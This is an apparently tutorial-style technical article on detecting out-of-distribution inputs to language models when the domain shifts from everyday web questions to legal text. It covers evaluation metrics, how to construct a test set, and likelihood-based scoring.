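# Out-of-distribution detection in language models when the domain changes, as from web questions to legal text

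## What counts as out of distribution for a language model

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of spotting inputs that come from a different source than the texts a system's developers expected. Texts of the expected kind are in-distribution (ID). Suppose developers test an assistant on thousands of everyday web questions, such as how long to boil an egg or whether a cat can travel by train. It does well and they release it. Then a user pastes in a clause from a commercial lease, beginning "The Tenant shall indemnify and hold harmless the Landlord", and asks what it means. The assistant will produce a fluent reply, but the tests included no leases, so nobody knows how far to trust the reply. If a detector flags the clause, the system can instead abstain, ask for human feedback or gather more information, which are the options listed in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and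 How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021).

Whether the clause is out of distribution depends on what we compare it with, and for models trained on much of the public web, the obvious comparison is a bad one.

### What the model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The Tenant shall", the word "pay" might get a probability of 0.2 and "purr" something close to zero. Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, an article on language models in legal practice, describes text generation in these terms. For a whole text x of T tokens, the probabilities multiply:

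p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

where the upright bar means "given". Some detectors start from this product.

A language model's vocabulary suits some domains better than others. BERT was trained on generic text such as Wikipedia and children's books, and *LEGAL-BERT* (2020) points out that BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces suits that kind of text better than legal text. One version of LEGAL-BERT therefore uses a new vocabulary of the same size. A term missing from the vocabulary breaks into several pieces, so a legal passage can take more tokens than an everyday one with the same number of words.

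A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and at every layer it computes a vector for the token, called a hidden state. The basic version of BERT has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, so it computes 1,200 vectors for a clause of 100 tokens. These vectors depend on context. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that a mechanism called self-attention lets each token weight and gather information from the other tokens in the sequence. The vector for "party" in a lease therefore differs from the vector for "party" in a question about birthday cakes.

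Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict tokens across a large, varied body of text. In fine-tuning, developers continue training it on a smaller set suited to a particular task. "The training data" can mean either set.

### Why the builder has to declare the reference

Arora and colleagues give the standard definition, in which the detector has to decide whether a new input comes from the same distribution as the training set. This works well for a classifier fine-tuned on film reviews, because the reviews are the reference. A general assistant has no such clear reference, because its pretraining data covers a large part of the web, including a lot of legal text.

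The amount of legal text in general pretraining data varies by corpus. *SaulLM-7B* (2024), which describes a language model for law, took some of its legal text from a section of the Pile, a general pretraining corpus. The corpus in *SILO Language Models* (2023) draws on a collection of more than 6.5 million US state and federal court decisions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that the most heavily represented site in C4, a cleaned-up crawl of the English-language web, was patents.google.com, and that a significant portion of the text came from US government sites. *MultiLegalPile* (2023) reports that only around 0.1% of mC4, another general web corpus, is legal text, though 0.1% of a trillion tokens would still be a billion tokens. Some developers also deliberately add legal text from collections such as the 256-gigabyte *Pile of Law* (2022).

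Defining "out of distribution" as "absent from the training data" can misclassify inputs in both directions. The lease clause might well count as in-distribution, although nobody ever tested the assistant on a lease. A web question about a phone that went on sale last week is certainly absent from the training data, so it would count as out of distribution even though the assistant is meant to answer such questions.

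It is also very hard to establish that something was absent from a model's training data. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, estimates the overlap in meaning between a set of test images and the training corpora of open-source models. The result is a statistical bound: with 95% confidence, at least 90% of such models have an overlap of no more than 5%. This calculation requires the corpora, which a developer who builds on a closed model does not have. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem by training a character-level model from scratch on short stories written by GPT-4, then testing it on stories with typos that leave word lengths unchanged. The model had seen essentially no typos in training, so these inputs were new to it. The experiment is clean, but typos in short stories are very different from a change of domain to legal text such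 as a lease.

The workable alternative is for the detector's builder to declare an ID reference, a set of texts that represents the inputs the system should handle. In the running example, this could be 10,000 English questions from one month of the assistant's logs, in the live system's prompt template. The declaration should include the template because, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model can look robust when a benchmark resembles its pretraining data and still fail when the goals or the interaction protocol change. Users also adapt their prompts to the model's responses, so a reference from March may not represent September's traffic well.

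An odd input is not necessarily OOD, even when the developer has declared a reference distribution. If the reference is a web-question site, a question about a fourteenth-century coin is rare but comes from the right source. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) distinguishes OOD detection from anomaly detection, which looks for inputs that differ greatly from the other data points, whether or not the distribution has changed. More seriously, the paper argues that a supervised model can only show that an input leads to atypical representations or uncertain predictions, and that neither is the same as being inside or outside the training distribution. Declaring a reference does not answer this objection, but it does let a developer count the detector's mistakes by running it on texts whose source is known and checking which ones it flags.

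### Domain shift and semantic shift

A text can differ from the reference in how it is written or in what it is about. For classification tasks, Arora and colleagues formalize this by splitting the features of an input into semantic features φ_s and background features φ_b. The semantic features vary with the label y, while the background features have the same distribution whatever the label, so that p(φ_b | y) = p(φ_b). In their example of film and book reviews, words like "best" signal praise in both, but "book" replaces "movie" in the book reviews.

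A domain shift is a change in the text's background features, meaning its source, style, vocabulary or format. Arora and colleagues call this "background shift", and other papers call it "covariate shift" or "non-semantic shift". A semantic shift is a change in the classes or meanings the task concerns, while style and source stay similar, as when a flight-booking system gets a request for meal vouchers.

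Suppose the reference data consists of web questions about cooking, travel and pets. A food-safety regulation on how long cooked rice may be left at room temperature is a domain shift, because it covers a familiar subject in unfamiliar statutory prose. A question from the same website about whether a landlord can keep a deposit is a semantic shift, because it raises a new topic in the same chatty style.

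| Input | Subject | Style and source | Relation to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I reheat rice twice?" | food | web question | ID |
| Regulation on storing cooked food | food | statute | domain shift; far OOD |
| "Can my landlord keep my deposit?" | tenancy law | web question | semantic shift; near OOD |
| Court opinion on a withheld deposit | tenancy law | judicial prose | both shifts; far OOD |

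Near OOD inputs share the style of the reference data but differ in topic or intent. Far OOD inputs differ in domain and often in meaning. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on image classification, makes a similar distinction and describes near OOD inputs as harder to detect because they closely resemble the reference data.

*COOkeD*, however, treats inputs with only a covariate shift as in-distribution, on the ground that a classifier should be able to cope with them. Under this rule a detector would not flag the food-safety regulation, which is too lenient for an assistant that nobody has tested on statutes. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) also concentrates on semantic shift, and leaves changes of domain mainly to domain generalization, a separate field that tries to make models work well on new domains. But according to *Handling Out-of-Distribution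 Data* (2025), another survey, a language model's performance can degrade abruptly on highly specialised jargon. A detector meant to catch the change from web questions to legal text therefore has to treat a change of domain as OOD even when the subject is familiar.

A weakness of this division is that it depends on labels, which an assistant that answers open questions doesn't have. Labels also change with the task. If the task were to sort documents into contracts, statutes and court opinions, formal style would help predict the label, so it would count as semantic. The same pair of texts can therefore fall under either kind of shift, depending on the task.

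The most obvious pair for a legal test, web questions and court opinions, is in the bottom row of the table. The opinions are about law, but they are also much longer, full of citations, and mostly in the third person and past tense. A detector that separates the two sets perfectly may be responding to any of these differences. Arora and colleagues note that the two shifts often happen together, and they sort their dataset pairs by whichever is more prominent. In their experiments, the better type of detector depended on the type of shift. To find out what a detector responds to, a developer also needs inputs from the two middle rows.

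### The OOD score, AUROC and FPR95

A detector reduces each input to one number, the OOD score, whatever signal it uses. The direction of the score varies between papers. Lang and colleagues let a higher score mean that an input is less like the reference and so more likely to be OOD, while Arora and colleagues flag an input when its score falls below a threshold. Either convention works if the developer fixes it in advance.

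AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual summary of a detector's performance. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the probability that a random out-of-distribution input scores higher than a random in-distribution input. Suppose three web questions score 2, 3 and 6, and three legal passages score 4, 5 and 9. The passages at 4 and 5 each outscore two of the questions, and the passage at 9 outscores all three. Seven of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A tie would count as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and reversing the direction of this detector's scores would give 2/9, or about 0.22.

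Only the order matters. If the top passage scored 900 instead of 9, the AUROC would stay at 0.78.

AUROC covers all thresholds, but a working detector has to use one. FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positive class. Papers differ on which class is positive. Arora and colleagues take OOD as positive and call the measure FAR95, the share of ID inputs that the detector flags as OOD when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. Lang and colleagues observe that ID is usually the positive class, and they define FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when it accepts 95% of the ID inputs.

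The six scores show how much the two definitions of FPR95 can differ. With only three texts of each kind, reaching 95% requires classifying all three correctly. To catch every legal passage, the detector must flag everything from 4 upward, which also flags the web question at 6 and gives an FPR95 of 0.33, the share of web questions wrongly flagged. To accept every web question, it must accept everything up to 6, which misses the legal passages at 4 and 5 and gives an FPR95 of 0.67, the share of legal passages missed. Readers therefore need to know which definition a paper uses to interpret its FPR95.

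### What a detector can get at

The scores a developer can compute depend on their level of access to the model. There are roughly three levels: the text alone, the model's output probabilities, and its weights, which give the hidden states.

A detector that sees only the text can use word counts, length measurements and anything a separate model can compute from the text. These signals can separate some domains well. Arora and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts, using examples of both film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 1.00. However, this method needs samples of the OOD text beforehand, which a developer worried about unforeseen inputs does not have.

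Output probabilities have become harder to get from hosted models, which run on the vendor's machines. In July 2025 Google introduced log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud platform. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, described them as a way to see the score of each chosen token and its top alternatives. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users later reported that the preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 had started to reject the log-probabilities setting. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, asked whether this was a bug and was told that it was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, though a user in the other thread had lost them on 2.5 as well.

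Only some OpenAI models can return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings unless reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so those two never return log-probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers a layer for running code written for OpenAI's interface on Claude models, lists both log-probability fields as ignored. Most unsupported fields there produce no error, so a developer who moves a detector across may not notice at first that it no longer receives log-probabilities.

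Even where log-probabilities remain available, they cover the reply rather than the input text. A detector that scores a lease clause by how probable it is needs the probabilities of the clause's own tokens, but OpenAI's `message.output_text.logprobs` setting returns those of the reply. The reply's probabilities can serve as a measure of confidence in the answer, but they are not always available. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who wanted them for classification labels got an empty list after turning on structured output.

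A developer who builds on a hosted model can run a second, open-weight model alongside it and compute the score there, and must do so if the detector needs hidden states. The score then comes from the second model's probabilities and vectors, which may differ from those of the model that writes the answer.

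## Building a test set from web questions and legal text

A detector's score is hard to interpret without knowing which texts it was tested on. If an assistant is built for everyday web questions, its detector can almost certainly distinguish those questions from court opinions, but a program that counts characters can too, because the opinions are much longer. A more informative test set requires planning, mainly about which differences between the two groups to keep.

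### The construction procedure

The procedure starts with the declared ID reference, here the 10,000 questions from the assistant's logs. A developer without logs has to use a public dataset instead, and its quirks become part of the reference. Natural Questions, for example, stores real Google queries in lower case without question marks, so a detector fitted to it might flag an ordinary question because it begins with a capital letter.

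The next choice is the OOD source. For far OOD, researchers usually pair two different datasets. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, use online discussions from 20 Newsgroups as the reference and take OOD texts from sources such as IMDB film reviews. For near OOD, they split a single dataset by class, for instance one AG News topic against the other three. The developer should record the exact split. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, treated weather and restaurant requests as OOD in SNIPS, a set of user commands with seven intents. They noted that an earlier study had used a different split without describing it explicitly, so two results on SNIPS can come from different tests.

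The developer then separates the texts by purpose. Fitting data, all of it ID, is used to estimate what normal inputs look like. Development data includes some OOD texts and is used to choose between signals. Calibration data consists of ID texts held back to set the threshold, for instance by conformal calibration. The developer doesn't use the test data until all these choices are final. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026), a study of how hidden states change from layer to layer, separates its data this way, with four sets for each task. Only the 200 to 250 texts in the ID reference set determine the scale and center of the distance score.

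All texts from the same document or user should go into the same split. Two passages from one court opinion share the parties' names, and two questions from one user often share a subject, so shuffling the texts and assigning them individually can put related texts in different splits.

Duplicates are a bigger problem in law than on most of the web, because courts quote statutes and each other, and contracts reuse standard clauses. Public datasets also overlap. For example, LexGLUE contains CaseHOLD, and some LegalBench tasks use contracts from CUAD. One way to find near-duplicates is to break each text into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and count how many runs two texts share. Two lease clauses that differ only in the tenant's name will have most of their runs in common. The developer should remove such matches between splits but can keep more of them within a split, since a sample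 of contracts without boilerplate would not look much like real contracts.

Last, the developer fixes the direction of the score. Reversing the sign would correct a detector that ranks the test set backward, but the developer would need the test labels to know that, and a live system has no labels. According to Saghir, the developer can legitimately choose the sign on labelled validation data if the method is then described as semi-supervised. Choosing it on the test labels measures only how well the two classes can be separated. For a test on Civil Comments, a set of online comments rated for toxicity, Saghir fixed the features, direction, reference texts and sample sizes before extracting any features from the official test set. Saghir reports both this test and an earlier validation stage, which was inconclusive.

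### Public sources of web and legal text

| Dataset | Contents | Size | One item |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | questions from Google's search suggestions | 5,810 questions | a short factual question |
| Natural Questions | Google queries with Wikipedia pages | about 307,000 training examples | a query, typically of eight words or more, and a page |
| C4 | cleaned-up English web pages | about 365 million pages, 156 billion tokens | a page, about 430 tokens on average |
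| CaseHOLD | passages from US court decisions | over 53,000 questions | a passage with five candidate holdings |
| LegalBench | legal reasoning tasks | 162 tasks | varies by task, from a clause to a short set of facts |
| LexGLUE | seven legal datasets | varies by dataset | from a contract provision to a full judgment |
| CUAD | commercial contracts with 41 types of clause marked | 510 contracts | a contract of a few pages to over a hundred |
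| Pile of Law | court opinions, contracts, rules, legislative records | about 256 GB | varies by source |

WebQuestions and Natural Questions are the obvious substitutes for the assistant's logs, but both favor questions with a factual answer and are unlikely to contain one like "what should I name my rabbit". Natural Questions also supplies a whole Wikipedia page with each query. If a developer includes these pages by mistake, the reference set will consist mostly of encyclopedia text.

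The legal datasets need more preparation. Researchers built several of them to test whether a model can do legal work, so their items often include instructions and answer options. In CaseHOLD, a model must pick the right holding, meaning the court's ruling on a point of law, from five candidates. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, describes LegalBench as covering six categories of legal reasoning in a variety of formats. A detector could flag an item because it lists five options, even if the detector can't recognize legal text. Arora and colleagues, in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, exclude such changes of task, reasoning that users usually know what a system is for. To test domain shift, the developer should reduce each item to its legal text.

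Pile of Law has the opposite problem, since it is so varied that a random sample mixes very different kinds of text. *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (Hou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists the dataset's contents as court opinions, contracts, administrative rules and legislative records. The dataset also contains legal questions from Reddit, many of them as informal as anything in the assistant's logs. Drawing a set number of texts from each source lets the developer control the mixture. Hou and colleagues give the size as 291.5 GB, but the title of the dataset's own paper gives 256 GB, so the developer should record which version they downloaded.

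### What each pairing tests

Pairing WebQuestions with full court opinions is the easiest option to build, but it is also the least informative, because the questions are only a few words long, while the opinions often run to thousands. A detector that does well on this pairing would flag an entire judgment pasted in by a user, but might miss a single sentence from a lease.

Testing web questions against legal questions removes most of the difference in length and style. This makes it a near-OOD test, which can be hard. Arora and colleagues used the five most common categories of HuffPost news as the reference and the other 36 as OOD. Even with labelled examples of both groups to train on, a word-count classifier reached an AUROC of only 0.72. Legal questions may be easier to detect because they contain words like "landlord" and "sue", but the news result is a reason not to expect the near-perfect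 scores common in far-OOD tests.

A test set can pair web pages with legal documents, such as C4 with CUAD. Both are prose and are easy to cut into passages of similar length, which leaves style, vocabulary and subject as the main differences. This would be a sensible test for a tool that summarizes web pages. It suits the question-answering assistant less well, because a threshold set on C4 would be based on web pages, which people rarely type into the assistant.

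A fourth pairing sets everyday questions against regulations on food hygiene, animal transport or airline luggage, which helps to separate the effect of style from that of subject. A detector that flags court opinions but not these regulations is probably responding to subject matter, while one that flags the regulations but not legal questions from the web is probably responding to style.

### How legal text differs from general English

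Lawyers and computer scientists agree that legal English is unusual. Mik argues that it has its own word distributions and long, unusual sentences, but measures neither.

Measurements of predictability are available in a paper with a different purpose. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *DivScore*, built a detector of AI-written text for law and medicine. As part of this work they measured the average entropy of human-written legal text under Mistral 7B, an open-weight language model, before any legal fine-tuning. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it is zero when the model is certain. The average was 1.35 for Australian legislation and court documents and 1.72 for answers on Law Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about law. If the paper uses natural logarithms, the first figure corresponds to a choice between about 3.9 equally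 likely tokens and the second to about 5.6. (The formula in the paper counts only the token that actually occurs, which could never average more than 0.37, so the figures presumably come from the usual sum over the whole vocabulary.)

The formal documents were therefore easier to predict than the forum answers. The standard deviations were 0.29 and 0.31, and if both sets of values were normally distributed, ranking texts by entropy alone would separate them with an AUROC of about 0.81, with lower entropy indicating the formal documents. A developer who assumed that legal text must be harder for a general model to predict would set the direction backward. Both sources are about law, so this compares two styles of legal writing, and Chen and colleagues' figures include no everyday web questions. Length could also explain part of the gap, since a model usually predicts better with more context.

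The same contrast appears in detecting AI-written text. Binoculars, a detector that compares the probabilities from two related models, had an AUROC of 0.95 at telling GPT-4o's answers from human ones on Law Stack Exchange. On the Australian documents, its AUROC fell to 0.38, worse than guessing. It reached 0.98 on the same documents when the AI text came from DeepSeek-V3, so legal style alone does not explain the drop.

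Chen and colleagues explain such failures with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts text from another:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all possible texts x and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A simpler version sums over single words. If "shall" is one word in 100 in leases and one in 1,000 on the web, it adds 0.01 × log₂(10), or about 0.033 bits, to the divergence of leases from the web.

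Their theorem concerns three distributions: P for human text, Q′ for text from the AI model being detected, and Q for the model inside the detector. It states that the detector's AUROC rises with

δ = D_KL(P ‖ Q′) − D_KL(Q ‖ Q′)

The first term is large when human and AI text differ, and the second is large when the detector's own model is a poor match for the AI text. In a specialized field, the argument goes, the AI text comes close to human legal writing while the general-purpose detector remains far from both. The first term shrinks, the second grows and the detector loses its advantage. Assuming that the scores for both kinds of text follow normal distributions, the proof arrives at

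AUROC = Φ( δ / √(σ_P² + σ_Q′²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the σ terms are the spreads of the two groups' scores.

The proof expresses each group's mean score as an entropy plus a divergence, then drops the entropies when subtracting one mean from the other. This is valid only if the two entropies are equal, which the proof doesn't justify. The theorem is also about who wrote a text, and none of its three distributions represents general English, so it doesn't measure the distance between legal text and web questions.

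Arora and colleagues found that repeated text can greatly increase the probability a language model assigns, so a contract that uses "the Licensee" forty times might receive a higher probability for that reason. If no figures have been published for the chosen pair, a developer can measure the differences by comparing average sentence length, the share of distinct words and how much each sample shrinks under an ordinary file-compression program. The samples should contain the same number of words, because longer samples repeat more.

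### When legal text is the reference

For a law firm's assistant, the running example is reversed. The reference texts are contracts and legal opinions, and a question about reheating rice is OOD. The developer can't evaluate this case by reversing the scores from the earlier test, because the detector has to be fitted to the legal texts instead.

Swapping the reference and OOD datasets can change the results a lot. Arora and colleagues tested a language-model detector on SNLI and MNLI, two datasets of sentence pairs used to test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from the other. The AUROC was 0.967 with SNLI as the reference and MNLI as OOD, but 0.757 with the roles reversed. MNLI covers a wider range of genres, which may explain the gap, since a detector fitted to a broad reference is less likely to flag a narrower dataset as unusual. By this reasoning, detecting web questions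 against a reference of leases should be easier than detecting leases against a reference of web questions on all topics.

Only one published study appears to test everyday questions against legal text directly. Zhang and colleagues used a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for law, with the legal dataset CaseHOLD as in-distribution (ID) data and questions from three other datasets as out-of-distribution (OOD) data. BoolQ contains yes/no questions that people typed into Google, SQuAD 2.0 contains questions about Wikipedia passages, and PIQA covers everyday physical tasks. They scored each input by the ratio between the likelihoods that the original and fine-tuned models assigned to it.

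| OOD questions, with CaseHOLD as ID | AUROC, scoring the question | AUROC, scoring the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.387 | 0.888 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.246 | 0.908 |
| PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 |

For BoolQ, the closest of the three to web questions, scoring the question ranked the inputs backward. Scoring the generated answer worked much better, but Zhang and colleagues tried four versions of the score, and the best one depended on the domain. With competition mathematics as the reference and BoolQ as OOD, the probability of the answer given the question did best, at 0.751. On CaseHOLD against BoolQ, that version scored 0.131. A developer who chose it using the mathematics data and then applied it to law would have a detector that was wrong most of the time.

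The study covers one legal model and one legal dataset, and CaseHOLD's multiple-choice items differ from bare questions in format as well as domain. No published test seems to use web questions as the reference and legal documents as OOD, which is the case this assistant needs.

A legal reference also needs a defined scope. If it consists of US court opinions, a Scottish lease differs from them in document type, jurisdiction and vocabulary, although most people would call both legal. The developer has to decide whether the assistant should handle Scottish leases and, if so, include some in the reference. A flagged web question may be easy to deal with. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the score to choose which model answers, so the question about rice could go to a general assistant.

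### Boundary cases

Ordinary people often ask legal questions online, so the assistant's logs will contain some. If the developer leaves them in the reference and labels similar questions OOD in the test set, the same kind of text carries both labels and no detector can do well. The developer should decide at the start whether the assistant is meant to answer questions about deposits and speeding fines. If so, those questions are ID; otherwise, the developer removes them from every ID split and uses them as near OOD. Law Stack Exchange and the Reddit questions in Pile of Law are convenient sources of near-OOD questions. Chen and colleagues used 15,393 of the Reddit questions as material for training their detector.

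News about court cases is also hard to label. A report on a murder trial is about law and may quote the judge at length, but it is still journalism. It is ID when the reference is C4, which contains a lot of news, and OOD when the reference is web questions, as news on any other subject would be. Labelling texts by source and recording the subject separately keeps these distinctions clear.

Web crawls also contain contracts and terms of service. If legal text makes up about 0.1% of the reference set, as estimated earlier for the web corpus mC4, then 10,000 web pages would include about ten legal ones. These hardly affect the AUROC, but at a threshold that flags 1% of the reference set, or 100 pages, they could make up a tenth of the apparent false alarms. The developer should read the highest-scoring in-distribution texts before counting them as mistakes.

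Many real inputs are mixtures, as when a user pastes in a lease clause and asks what it means. In a controlled experiment with mixed inputs, Arora and colleagues added 25 to 200 words of unrelated text to short film reviews, using Wikipedia text for the ID examples and online comments for the OOD ones. A developer could do the same with everyday questions, adding a recipe to some and a contract clause to others, to measure how much legal text it takes before the detector responds.

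It is better to keep borderline texts as a separate group, with its own results, than to discard them. In the Civil Comments test, Saghir counted comments with a toxicity rating of at most 0.10 as ID and those of at least 0.80 as OOD, and left out the comments in between. This makes the labels cleaner, but a live system still receives inputs like the ones left out.

### A worked design

The following design is an illustration with invented counts. In this example, the assistant is not meant to answer legal questions, so the developer has removed them from the logs and kept 10,000 everyday questions.

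| Group of texts | Fitting | Development | Calibration | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday web questions (ID) | 6,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Passages from contracts and court opinions (far OOD) | 0 | 300 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Regulations on food, travel and pets (far OOD) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| Legal questions from web forums (near OOD) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| Length-matched subset: web questions | – | – | – | 250 |
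| Length-matched subset: contract and opinion passages | – | – | – | 250 |

The length-matched texts come from the test groups above them, so they don't add to the total. The OOD texts in the development set should come from different sources than those in the test set, for example US contracts for development and Australian ones for testing. Otherwise, the developer may choose a signal that detects one publisher's formatting.

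Contracts and court opinions are too long to use whole, so the developer cuts passages of up to 512 tokens, the same limit Saghir uses. The passages should start at random points in the document. The opening of a court opinion is mostly names, dates and docket numbers, so a test set made of openings would mainly test whether the detector can recognize those details.

To build the length-matched subset, the developer sorts the test questions and the contract and opinion passages into ranges of token length, then takes equal numbers from each range:

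| Tokens | Web questions | Legal passages | Kept from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 10 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 10–19 | 700 | 50 | 50 |
| 20–39 | 250 | 150 | 150 |
| 40–79 | 50 | 250 | 50 |
| 80–512 | 0 | 550 | 0 |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,000 | 250 |

Only a sixth of the questions and a quarter of the legal passages remain, so the result applies only to long questions and short legal passages. Saghir notes the same limitation in a spam test that kept only 30% of the inputs. Splitting more of the contracts into single clauses would increase the overlap in length. A subset this small also makes the AUROC somewhat uncertain. In one of Saghir's tests, on ironic tweets with 310 examples in each class, its 95% interval ran from 0.396 to 0.474.

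Each OOD group needs its own AUROC. Suppose the detector gets 0.99 on the contracts and opinions, 0.95 on the regulations and 0.60 on the forum questions. Pooling all 2,000 OOD texts gives 0.88, which looks respectable but does not represent any of the three groups. Adding another 500 forum questions with the same AUROC would lower the pooled figure to 0.83, even though the detector had not changed.

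## Scoring an input by how probable the model finds it

A language model computes a probability for any text, so using that probability as the OOD score takes the least extra computation. A model that has learned to predict everyday web questions should give a lease clause a low probability, but the probability also depends heavily on length, and text from an unfamiliar source is sometimes easier to predict than familiar text. Dividing the probability by a second model's probability removes part of the problem, though published results vary widely with the data.

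### Log-likelihood and perplexity

The probability of a whole text is a product of many numbers below one, so it quickly becomes too small to handle. Detectors use its logarithm, the log-likelihood, which turns the product into a sum. Putting a minus sign in front makes higher values mean less probable text:

NLL(x) = −log p(x) = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token with a probability of 0.05 adds about 3 nats to the sum, and a token with a probability of 0.135 adds about 2. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens T gives the per-token figure, and perplexity is the exponential of that figure:

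perplexity(x) = exp( NLL(x) / T )

A perplexity of 20 corresponds to an even choice among 20 tokens at every step. The following numbers are invented, but not unrealistic:

| Input | Tokens | Nats per token | Total nats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday web question | 10 | 3 | 30 | 20.1 |
| Legal passage | 400 | 2 | 800 | 7.4 |

The legal passage has a much higher total negative log-probability than the question but a lower average per token, so a detector that used perplexity would wrongly rank the question as further out of distribution. The total ranks the pair correctly only because the legal passage is longer, so a 400-token question about a wedding cake would also score in the hundreds.

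The per-token average also has weaknesses. Chen and colleagues' measurements of Australian legislation and court documents suggest that formal legal text can be quite easy to predict. A word split into several tokens can also lower the average, because its last tokens are often nearly certain given the first. Averages over short texts are also noisy, so one unusual surname can make a ten-token question look OOD. If the values for single tokens were independent and had a standard deviation of 3 nats, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.15 nats over 400 tokens but 0.95 over 10.

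### Why unfamiliar data can be more probable

Rankings can be backward even when every input has the same size, as in the best-known examples, which come from images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that computes an exact probability density for an image, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured probability in bits per dimension, where lower values mean more probable images. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits, while photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset averaged only 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image in favor of SVHN, which the model was not trained on.

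The whole distribution of SVHN scores had shifted toward higher likelihood, so a few odd images did not cause the effect. It also appeared throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. Nalisnick and colleagues found it in other kinds of model too, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image piece by piece much as a language model predicts text. But when they trained a model on SVHN instead, it did not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

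Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that there is nothing paradoxical here, and they make the point with a single dimension. Suppose the reference is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the model has learned it perfectly. The OOD data also has mean 0, but its standard deviation ε is much smaller. The expected log density is

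E[log p(X)] = −½ log 2π − ½ for ID data

E[log p(X)] = −½ log 2π − ½ε² for OOD data

The OOD data has the higher density when ε is below 1, because it lies near the peak of the curve. With ε = 0.1, a detector that flags low density would have an AUROC of about 0.06, even though its model has no error.

The same failure could occur with text if a narrow source falls within the range of a broad one. Everyday questions cover topics from rabbits to train tickets, while many contracts reuse the same standard clauses. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failure is especially common when the OOD data is "simpler" than the training data.

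One response is to flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed such a test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, because samples from a distribution need not fall where its density is highest. In many dimensions, for example, samples from a normal distribution lie in a thin shell around the center, with almost none at the center. The test compares an input's likelihood with the likelihoods the model usually assigns, and it detected the OOD images in several of the difficult cases. In the worked example, if web questions average 3 nats per token, the legal passage at 2 nats would stand out, but the test would miss a legal passage that also averaged 3 nats.

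### A ratio of two probabilities

The other response is to ask whether some alternative source explains the text better than the reference does. Suppose ID texts come from a distribution p_in and OOD texts from p_out. The likelihood ratio is

S(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

and the detector flags x when the ratio is high. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, shows that no other test does better. For any fixed rate of false alarms, the test based on this ratio misses the fewest OOD inputs. That holds at every threshold, so the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC.

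Zhang and Wischik reach the same score by Bayes' rule. If a share α of all inputs is OOD, the probability that x is OOD is

P(OOD | x) = 1 / (1 + (1 − α) / (α · S(x)))

The chance that an input is legal text rises with S. If 2% of inputs are legal text and a clause is 100 times as probable under the legal distribution as under the web-question distribution, that chance is about 67%.

The lemma assumes that both distributions are known exactly. A developer can estimate p_in from the reference, but not p_out, which covers whatever users might send. Practical methods replace p_out with a proxy, a distribution that represents the developer's assumptions about OOD data. A detector based on raw likelihood in effect uses a constant as its proxy, which assumes that every possible input is equally likely to turn up as OOD. This is a poor assumption for text because nearly all possible strings of characters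 are gibberish that almost nobody sends.

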